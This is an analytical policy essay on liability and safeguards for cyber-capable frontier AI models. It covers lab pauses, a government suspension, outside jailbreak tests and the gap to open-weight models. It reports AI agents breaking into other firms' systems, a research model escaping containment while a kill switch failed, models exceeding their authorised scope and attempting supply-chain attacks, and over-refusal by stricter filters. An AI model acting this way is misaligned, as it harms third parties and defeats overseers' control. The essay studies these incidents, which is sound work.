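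Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which proposes a federal system for testing frontier models, says that compliance should not by itself give a lab immunity or a presumption against liability under state law. By contrast, the 2025 draft of SB 813 let a certified lab use its certificate as a defence in court. Certification would give labs a clear target, which has some value while nobody knows what reasonable care means. But attackers keep finding new jailbreaks after an audit ends, so a defence that lasts as long as the certificate would weaken the lab's reason to keep fixing them.

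Friedman proposes shared residual liability to address the judgment-proof problem. If one lab caused a disaster and could not pay for all of it, the other frontier labs would have to cover some or all of the rest. Because each lab would have money at stake in its rivals' safeguards, it would have a reason to share safety techniques and report reckless behaviour. American nuclear law similarly requires every reactor operator to contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance.

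Shared liability works for reactors partly because a regulator inspects them all and their technology is well understood. Labs know much less about each other's tests, and OpenAI's rivals could hardly have prevented a breach inside a network they couldn't see. A careful lab might also have to pay heavily for a careless lab's failures, which weakens its incentive to be careful. Sharing liability wouldn't help the hospital either, since any frontier lab could pay a $12 million claim by itself.

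Shared liability could also conflict with competition law. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports on a proposed class action in which AI users claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by working together to slow AI development. On 16 November, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. The ruling did not decide whether the alleged collaboration was illegal. Still, a lab that could be sued both for moving too fast and for agreeing with rivals to slow down will want clear permission before it starts policing those rivals. A law that created shared liability would need to specify what labs may discuss.

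Requiring safety documentation would do more for ordinary victims. Before releasing or testing a model, a lab would have to write down the attacks it expected, the safeguards it relied on, how well those safeguards had performed and what result would make it stop. A court could then compare the plan with what happened, which is much easier than deciding what a careful lab would have done. If OpenAI had had a written rule to end a test after any unexplained internet access, the decision to continue in June would have been hard to defend. Labs might write plans too vague to break, so an independent reviewer would have to check them.

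Documentation of this kind helps to prove carelessness but doesn't connect a particular attack to a particular model. The hospital needs usage logs to make that connection, and it may take longer than Anthropic's 30-day retention period to discover a break-in and find a lawyer. Requiring labs to preserve the records of accounts they have banned for hacking, and to search them when a victim asks through a court, would be a small change compared with strict liability and would probably help the hospital more.

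Uncertain causation is also the best argument against stronger liability, because a lab could have to pay for attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway with an open-weight model. Ordinary negligence law guards against this but goes too far, because a lab that contributed to 40% of the attacks pays for none of them. A court could instead make the lab pay 40% of each hospital's loss. The lab would then pay about the right total, although some hospitals would receive money for attacks that would have happened anyway, and others would receive too little.

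California's Supreme Court did something comparable in 1980 for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug. The women couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This would be a poor rule for AI models. The pills were identical, but some models are much harder to misuse than others, so a popular lab with strong filters would owe more than a small one with none.

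Small and open developers also complain that the cost of lawyers and compliance would leave the field to a few rich companies. The statutes already deal with much of this. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But negligence law has no such threshold, and a strict enough court might decide that merely publishing a capable open-weight model was careless.

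That would remove a source of misuse, but also the kind of tool that Hugging Face used when the hosted models refused to help. Liability would also fall mainly on developers that American courts can reach. A gang could keep using a foreign model, so the hospital would be no safer, while an American open-weight developer might give up. Liability therefore works better against careless hosting and testing, where the lab stays in control, than against publication.

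The concealment objection has become stronger in 2026. California built its case against OpenAI partly on the company's own reports, and the most striking number in the case came from the company. Lawyers at other labs have probably noticed that such records can be used against them. A lab that investigates less has fewer damaging documents to hand over, and one that keeps a break-in quiet may never hear from victims who cannot identify it. On 16 September OpenAI promised, in a new disclosure framework that Reuters describes, to lean towards openness even when unsure whether an incident matters, and California sued it two months later.

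But OpenAI made that promise after a breach that Hugging Face had already made public, and Reuters notes that labs often disclosed other escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them. Labs were evidently slow to report even before the state sued, so dropping liability would not make them open. A legal duty to report would help more, with a penalty larger than what a lab could expect to save by hiding an incident. SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation is too small to deter a lab from hiding an incident that is likely to lead to a large claim.

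Lawmakers could also protect the reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting labs combine and anonymise some of them, so that governments learn from incidents without punishing the labs that look hardest for problems. Under American law, plaintiffs seeking damages for an air accident can't use the official accident board's reports as evidence, but they can prove the same facts with witnesses and records. A similar rule for AI would let a lab report a near miss to the government without the report becoming evidence against it in a damages suit, as long as the lab also had to tell anyone whose systems its agents had entered.

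## What the labs have done, and what it cost them

No court has yet decided whether a lab must pay when criminals use its model, so the best evidence of how labs respond to pressure is their past decisions. Some of these required little sacrifice. For example, a lab that gives a security team free access may gain a paying customer later. But a lab that pauses training on a model it hopes to sell loses time to its rivals, so a pause is harder to dismiss as marketing.

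### Helping defenders and winning customers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company instead gave access to launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. After the preview, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

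The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value. At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens, but Anthropic gives up only the computing needed to process them and any sales it would have made anyway. If computing came to 40% of the price (an invented figure), it would cost Anthropic $40 million. A partner that builds its security checks around Mythos while it is free will probably pay to keep using it later. The $4 million brings in no usage fees, so it is better evidence of generosity, but it is a small sum for a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May.

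In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet its security requirements. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect is a sensible way to ration access, but a rural hospital would not qualify. It would benefit only if its software supplier took part, produced a patch and got the hospital to install it.

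By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to checking, reporting and repairing them. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that the hardest part is installing patches without breaking fragile, understaffed systems that have to run continuously. Labs, they argue, can't do this for the systems' owners.

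OpenAI initially presented its approach as more open. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* reports that the company objected to limiting such tools to a small group of approved partners. Its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme sorts applicants by their identity, intended use and security. OpenAI monitors the most trusted users more closely and can withdraw their access. It plans to reach smaller infrastructure operators through intermediaries.

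In May OpenAI added Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. The Indian business newspaper Mint reports that the company launched Astra in September alongside a $1 billion pledge to widen access to defensive tools and training. If OpenAI provides most of that as free use of its own models, the same discount applies as for Anthropic's credits. However, OpenAI planned to limit the most advanced cyber work with Astra, its strongest model, to a small group of testers at first and extend access through Daybreak Blue later. This moved OpenAI close to the approach it had criticised.

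These schemes also benefit the labs commercially. Astra's standard safeguards block most exploit testing, so a security team that wants to use the model has to apply for vetted access. Once the team has gone through vetting and built its tools around one lab's model, it has less reason to switch. Mint warns about this lock-in. Ji and Lohn think labs have some incentive to invest in defence, because it improves their public image and protects software they use themselves, but that this incentive is far too weak to make the country secure.

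Anthropic gave up sales by withholding Mythos Preview, which it could have sold to everyone in April. On 2 June it wrote that no developer it knew of had yet built safeguards good enough for a general release of abilities like Mythos Preview's. A week later it released Fable 5, which depended on such safeguards. Anthropic could say that it had made the safeguards strong enough by sacrificing precision, since Fable 5 refused many harmless requests, but the change was still quick.

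### Pauses and delays

Both labs stopped some work after their agents broke into other companies' systems. Most of the stoppages involved reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| What the lab stopped | Trigger | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face breach and early signs of Astra's abilities | Two weeks | Over by 18 August |
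| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| OpenAI: Astra work that fell short of new security rules | Test results in early August | Several weeks for parts of the work | Astra launched in September |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | An escape on 20 September | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI: the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | Missed its planned October date | Shelved |
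| Anthropic: outside cyber tests and higher-risk training environments | Three break-ins disclosed in July | Several weeks for the training environments | Most work had resumed by 31 August |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company says its new monitoring system uses additional computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference (running a model to produce output) that it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that would leave about 83 of every 100 units of computing for the inference itself.

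If this applied to all of OpenAI's computing for a year, OpenAI would lose about two months' work, four times as much as it lost in the two-week pause. The real loss is smaller because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing, but it could still lose more work to permanent monitoring than to the pause that made the news.

The new rules also change what happens after an alert like the one in June, when OpenAI let the test continue. Staff used to need a reason to stop work. They are now expected to pause it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. If staff follow this rule, it fixes the containment failure, but it also delays research whenever they can't quickly explain a serious alert.

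The August pause was narrower than it sounded. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that product work, most deployment and most research continued. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to secure its network, because its agents had attacked its own systems too. Astra still reached customers about a month after OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the model might be at the Critical level.

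OpenAI's improved defences soon failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a machine can look up, and that the kill switch failed. OpenAI paused again and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, which they did using unknown software flaws and OpenAI's own configuration mistakes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports OpenAI's fairly limited assurance that it found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from the monitors the company itself had built.

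The exercise did help people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without knowing it was dangerous, but they did not release a new version until OpenAI told them about the flaw.

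I find the September pause more persuasive than the August one. In September the model had gained only limited internet access, whereas in August OpenAI was responding to a break-in that was already public. OpenAI also stopped far sooner in September than it had in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. The pause came before the first lawsuit over that breach, on 29 September, though OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected one.

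In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This may have been the most expensive of the labs' decisions, since OpenAI gave up the sales from a planned product. But businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI could have made the same choice purely to protect its customers and its reputation.

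Anthropic's pauses followed similar failures. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models, running without cyber safeguards, reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured a test. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions. The security news site OODA Loop reports that some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring at the end of August.

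Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused some new product features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). If each engineer costs $1 million a year, another invented figure, the company redirected $150 million of work a year, more than the face value of the Glasswing credits. Fortune (2026) reports that the move began in April, so the July break-ins can't have prompted it. But business customers pay for reliability and privacy, so a clearer sign of spending on safeguards is that Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Fable 5's cyber protections in the month before launch, by taking people from other teams.

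### The suspension of Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it chose to disable both models for everyone. Its older models remained available.

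The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration.

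Anthropic had good reason to play the problem down, but others shared its view. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the behaviour normal for any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, argued that the usual remedy is to tell the company and let it patch the weakness. Some reports suggest that Amazon did tell Anthropic before going to the White House.

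Amazon had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more, but it also sells rival models through its cloud business. Analysts told Roytburg that Amazon might not mind if Anthropic suffered a setback. Nobody has shown that this was the motive, and a company that runs so much of the internet could have been genuinely alarmed.

The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the group numbered more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

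By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and dedicated staff and computing for joint research. It opened a channel for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began building a team to monitor those reports around the clock. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, describe a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work on "protocols and standards" for future models.

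A lab can therefore fix a specific weakness in under three weeks when a government stops it from selling the product. But by Anthropic's account, the weakness gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, and the fix made the model worse for programmers. The government could force a fix even though there was no agreed way to decide which weaknesses needed one.

Anthropic hopes to fill that gap with its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which scores each one on four things:

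- how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily an attacker can find it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first test, because many other models could do the same. The scale would help a regulator ignore trivial jailbreaks. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, several of which sell the models it would apply to. They all have an interest in setting a high threshold for urgent repairs.

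The order also affected other labs. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to making such approval the long-term default. A lab that sees a rival lose its newest product over a narrow jailbreak has a reason to tighten its filters, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with officials, which may be easier.

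Politics makes it harder for other labs to draw a lesson from the order. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball as unable to tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or reflected extreme concern for national security. If other labs believe it was an attack, they will learn much less from it about the value of good safeguards.

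### Why a lab would rather not pause alone

Anthropic once promised to do voluntarily what the government made it do in June. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the company's commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safeguards. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

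Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments, so the pledge was weaker than many people thought. Supporters of the change also argued that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The new policy relies more on published plans and risk reports.

The new condition awkwardly requires a pause when competition is weak but allows labs to continue when it is strongest. If two labs follow it and are level with each other, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to pause, however dangerous both of their models are. A lab that is a year ahead can pause without losing much.

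Although it had dropped the pledge, Anthropic briefly paused particular kinds of training and testing in August, after its models had broken into real systems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI was holding back its largest run at the time, so for a few weeks Anthropic was more willing to continue than OpenAI, despite having the stronger reputation for caution.

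Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race". Labs have responded by calling for "pacing", in which everyone slows down together. Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed a letter in favour of it by the start of September. Anthropic says it supports pacing because its pre-release checks failed to reveal the behaviour behind the July break-ins, and because it expects monitoring to become harder as models improve.

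The call for pacing fits the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, but a lab that expects no agreement can also support one publicly and give up nothing. Anthropic is right to ask for pacing that others can verify, but verification would be difficult. OpenAI's own incident leaders didn't know for weeks what its agents were doing, and a rival or regulator would have to learn at least as much from outside. The antitrust suit over the labs' alleged collaboration gives them another reason to hesitate.

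### Doubts about the labs' motives

Mint argues that the labs are creating a danger and then selling protection from it. OpenAI and Anthropic released agents that can find and exploit flaws, and within months offered infrastructure operators subsidised tools to repair them. The newspaper suggests making labs partly liable for flaws that their agents identify and attackers exploit before defenders can patch them. This would give the labs a reason to help small organisations as well as large ones.

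The best reply is that somebody else would have built such models. Ji and Lohn point to early research suggesting that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, may be comparable to the leading American models at cyber tasks. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If so, defenders are better off starting early. But the leading labs set the pace that others follow, so they bear some responsibility for the arrival of these abilities. Mint itself accepts that the defensive programmes are welcome. The fair complaint is about who receives them and who bears the losses when they fall short.

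David Sacks has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules in their own favour, for example by supporting requirements that small competitors can't afford to meet. The Fable 5 suspension is a strange result for such a strategy, since the company most associated with warnings about AI lost its newest product. Anthropic also asked for clear rules that would apply to every frontier developer. These facts only partly answer the charge, because Anthropic could have tried to shape regulation in its favour and failed. The jailbreak scale is a better place to look for capture than the June order.

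Another complaint is that labs suffer for being open about danger. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". His remark was about marketing as much as openness. Anthropic used Mythos's dangerous abilities to advertise the model, then objected when officials treated it as dangerous. However, the order came after Amazon reported a weakness that Anthropic had not volunteered. OpenAI is a clearer example of a lab being punished for disclosure, because California used its own admissions against it.

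### Why the motives are hard to separate

It is hard to tell why OpenAI paused in August, because any of several pressures could have led it to do so. Hugging Face had made the breach public. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported that month that lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to investors who could punish either a scandal or a delay. Its safety framework called for stronger protections, and some of its staff presumably believed in them. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of the delay voluntarily, but OpenAI did so less than two months after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw a model.

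Anthropic moved its engineers before the July break-ins, and OpenAI paused in September before anyone sued it over Hugging Face, so those events can't have prompted the decisions. But similar pressures may still have influenced them. Anthropic began moving staff the same month it launched Glasswing, and it filed for its stock market listing in June, so it could have been preparing for larger customers or for investors.

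There are also very few labs to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic had similar incidents within weeks of each other, and both were planning to go public. A useful comparison would need a lab that faced the same competition without the legal threat, or the same legal threat without the publicity. The labs also choose which decisions to announce, and they have more reason to publicize pausing a dangerous test than carrying on after noticing a weakness, so the published cases probably make them look more careful than they are.

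Fable 5's new classifier is the only change with a reasonably clear cause. Anthropic added it while the government was keeping the product off the market, even though it thought the weakness was minor and knew the filter would annoy customers. The $4 million in donations might reflect conviction, but the sum is too small to be much evidence. OpenAI's monitoring could become a better test of conviction in a year or two. If by then a rival has dropped similar checks, public attention has faded and no law requires them, OpenAI will save a good deal of computing by dropping its own.

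## Outside tests of how well safeguards hold

Testers can measure whether labs' safeguards have become stronger, whatever the labs' motives. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this work.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. To test safeguards, AISI's experts pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak counts as a success if it reliably extracts forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The experts have found such a jailbreak for every system they have tested.

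However, the jailbreaks have become harder to find. AISI compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested for biological misuse. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

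This comparison covers only two systems, and AISI doesn't say whether they came from the same lab. Seven hours is also less than a day's work for a state-backed group like the one that misused Claude Code. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software can find the jailbreaks, hours of expert time will become a poor measure of how hard an attack is.

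Many outside tests measure how much a model could help an attacker who has already got past the safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI gave CAISI both the launch version and a version that refused fewer cyber requests. When the launch version refused, CAISI's testers used the other one. A high score on such a test is a reason to want strong safeguards, but it doesn't measure how strong they are.

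### Three generations of OpenAI models

OpenAI has published results for several of its models on the same set of hostile prompts. It tested each model without the filters that protect the commercial service and counted any unsafe help as a failure. The table shows the share of prompts each model refused.

| Type of misuse | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
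| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Astra failed on 8.5% of the cyber prompts, compared with 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. The comparison overstates Astra's advantage, because OpenAI's attacking models wrote the prompts to beat its older models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra must have learned something more general than how to recognise familiar attacks.

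GPT-5.6 Sol was no better than GPT-5.5 at refusing cyber prompts, as the two-point difference is well within the margin of error. But a test of the model alone misses the other layers of protection, which OpenAI had strengthened for that release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than those on previous models. Some of the extra blocked activity was probably legitimate work. OpenAI also used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks.

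GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in September after Astra, failed on 20.2% of the cyber prompts, more than twice Astra's rate. OpenAI rates Sol as less dangerous than Astra, so its weaker refusals matter less, but an attacker who can't get help from Astra may find Sol good enough.

Four private security firms also attacked Astra, this time with its safeguards on. OpenAI told them the stage at which each blocked request was stopped, which ordinary users can't see. To count as a cyber jailbreak, an attack had to get round OpenAI's rules, and the testers then checked how much of the model's hacking ability remained. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

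OpenAI's own search did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. Its testers could read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, so they had an easier task than the firms. The firms' failure suggests that the safeguards can resist attackers with limited access and time, but more jailbreaks may well exist.

### Biology is easier to protect

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested safeguards for OpenAI on both harmful and harmless requests. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about half. They also wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

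Suppose, for illustration, that one biology question in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million questions, Astra would refuse about 167 more harmful ones and about 37,000 more harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol. The second figure is probably too high if SecureBio's harmless requests resembled harmful ones more than ordinary questions do. In OpenAI's own test of the model alone, wrongful refusals rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

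Cyber safeguards block far more legitimate work than biology safeguards do, as Astra's low scores on defenders' tasks showed. Astra's stricter safeguards took little more away from defenders, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already completed only 5% of the proof-of-concept tasks and 8% of the mock attacks. These tasks resemble attacks much more closely than most harmless biology questions do, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but they fit AISI's view that misuse is easier to block without hurting customers in areas with fewer innocent uses.

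AISI often finds it much easier to jailbreak a model for purposes other than biological misuse. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies puts the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The 10-minute figure doesn't isolate cyber misuse, so it doesn't show exactly how far cyber safeguards lag behind biological ones.

A lab following its commercial interests would guard against biological misuse first, because few customers would notice the refusals. But a lab that feared a pandemic more than a wave of hacking would do the same, so the tests can't show which motive a lab has.

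### Some labs do much less

AISI found that some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break. More capable models weren't reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much effort companies put into their defences and which models they choose to protect.

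This is the best evidence that incentives matter, because it suggests that a weakly defended model usually reflects a company's choices. But AISI doesn't name the companies in these comparisons, so customers and investors can't punish careless labs or credit careful ones. AISI has a reasonable argument for discretion, since criminals could also use a public ranking to choose a model. AISI could give a lab time to improve and then publish its name with the results of a second test.

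The labs' own figures don't make up for this. OpenAI's jailbreak tests compare Astra only with the company's other models. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common jailbreak rating, which could eventually allow fairer comparisons if labs publish their scores.

### Hijacked and disobedient agents

Resistance to prompt injection has improved, as the economic models would predict for a problem that hurts paying customers. In OpenAI's automated tests with hostile instructions hidden in outside material, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%, a drop from 377 to 21 successful hijackings per 10,000 attempts. However, OpenAI used the same kind of automated attacker to train Astra, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often.

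The results for agents that exceed their authority are less consistent. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it couldn't solve its assigned problem. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in about 60% of cases and Astra never did. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

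Both results can be true, because OpenAI tested for a failure it already knew about, and Astra could have learned to avoid that failure without becoming more obedient in general. AISI tested for a different kind of misconduct and got a much less reassuring result, which is a good reason to have outsiders design some of the tests.

### How quickly labs repair a weakness

In 2025, testing with CAISI produced a proof-of-concept attack on an OpenAI system that worked about half the time. In the fastest known repair, OpenAI fixed the underlying problems within one business day of hearing about them, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025), a third-party summary of OpenAI's announcement. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the AI, so engineers may have been able to stop it by patching the software. The repair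 doesn't establish that a modified attack would have failed the next day.

Anthropic's fix for the Fable 5 jailbreak took less than three weeks. These two repairs involved different labs and different kinds of weakness, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical jailbreak keeps working and can't support an average like the ones in the studies of software patches.

OpenAI says that when it receives a jailbreak report, its staff reproduce the jailbreak, add a mitigation and test again, and that a team is on duty around the clock. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI retried cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports, along with systematic variations on established attacks. None produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. But OpenAI did the retesting itself, and its account of Astra's red-teaming includes no repair times.

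AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards offers a model for independent retesting. It began in May 2025 on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Roughly weekly meetings and repeated rounds of testing meant that the people who found a weakness could check whether a repair worked. Labs could publish the date of each serious report and the date an outside retest confirmed the repair, without revealing the attack technique.

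### Where attackers go instead

Even perfect test results wouldn't show how many attacks a safeguard prevented. Suppose a fix stops 100 criminals from using one lab's model, and 70 of them get equally good help elsewhere. The fix has prevented at most 30 attacks, even though all 100 would count as blocked in a test of that lab's model. Economists call this substitution, and it is the strongest practical argument against expecting much from any single lab's safeguards.

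For an attacker, the nearest substitute for a well-protected model may be another lab's hosted model. AISI found that basic jailbreaks work on some recent frontier models, and an attacker can switch to one of those at once. Waiting for open-weight models to catch up would take longer.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that two leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It used two kinds of test:

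- On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for cyber work.

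V4-Pro's lag on long attacks is therefore probably more than seven months. AISI treats the network tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and the networks lack active defenders. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

Neither safeguards nor price would deter an attacker from switching to open-weight models. AISI reports that refusals barely impeded its tests of these models. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

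However, the estimate is based on how long open-weight models took to match older models. GLM-5.2 came out in June and matched models from the previous November and February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest advances AISI had seen in April. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step network attack in one of AISI's ten attempts, while GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through an attack of the same length. No one could know in July how long open-weight models would take to match the April models.

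A joint test by AISI and CAISI later that month gives some reason for caution about the shrinking gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. Anyone who wants the best hacking model still has to get past a closed lab's safeguards, though a model like Kimi K3 may be enough to attack a poorly defended business.

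### What a few months are worth

AISI accepts that safeguards can't keep a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands forever, but argues that they can create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know about the ability and attackers can't yet use it cheaply. During that time, defenders can find and fix flaws with the same models that attackers want to use.

When an equally capable open-weight model will arrive soon, a safeguard provides less total benefit, but quick repairs matter more. If that model is four months away, a lab that leaves a serious jailbreak open for one month loses a quarter of the protection it could have provided, compared with a seventh if the model is seven months away. A lab therefore can't easily justify a slow repair by pointing out that attackers will soon have an open-weight alternative.

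Whether a few months are enough depends on who has to do the work. Suppose a software supplier needs two months to find and fix its flaws with a frontier model, and a water utility needs another month to install the update. A four-month buffer leaves a month to spare. But if the supplier first has to wait two months for access to a model that will do the work, the utility finishes a month late. Strict safeguards help in this case only if the lab approves the supplier quickly.

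## What customers do instead of waiting

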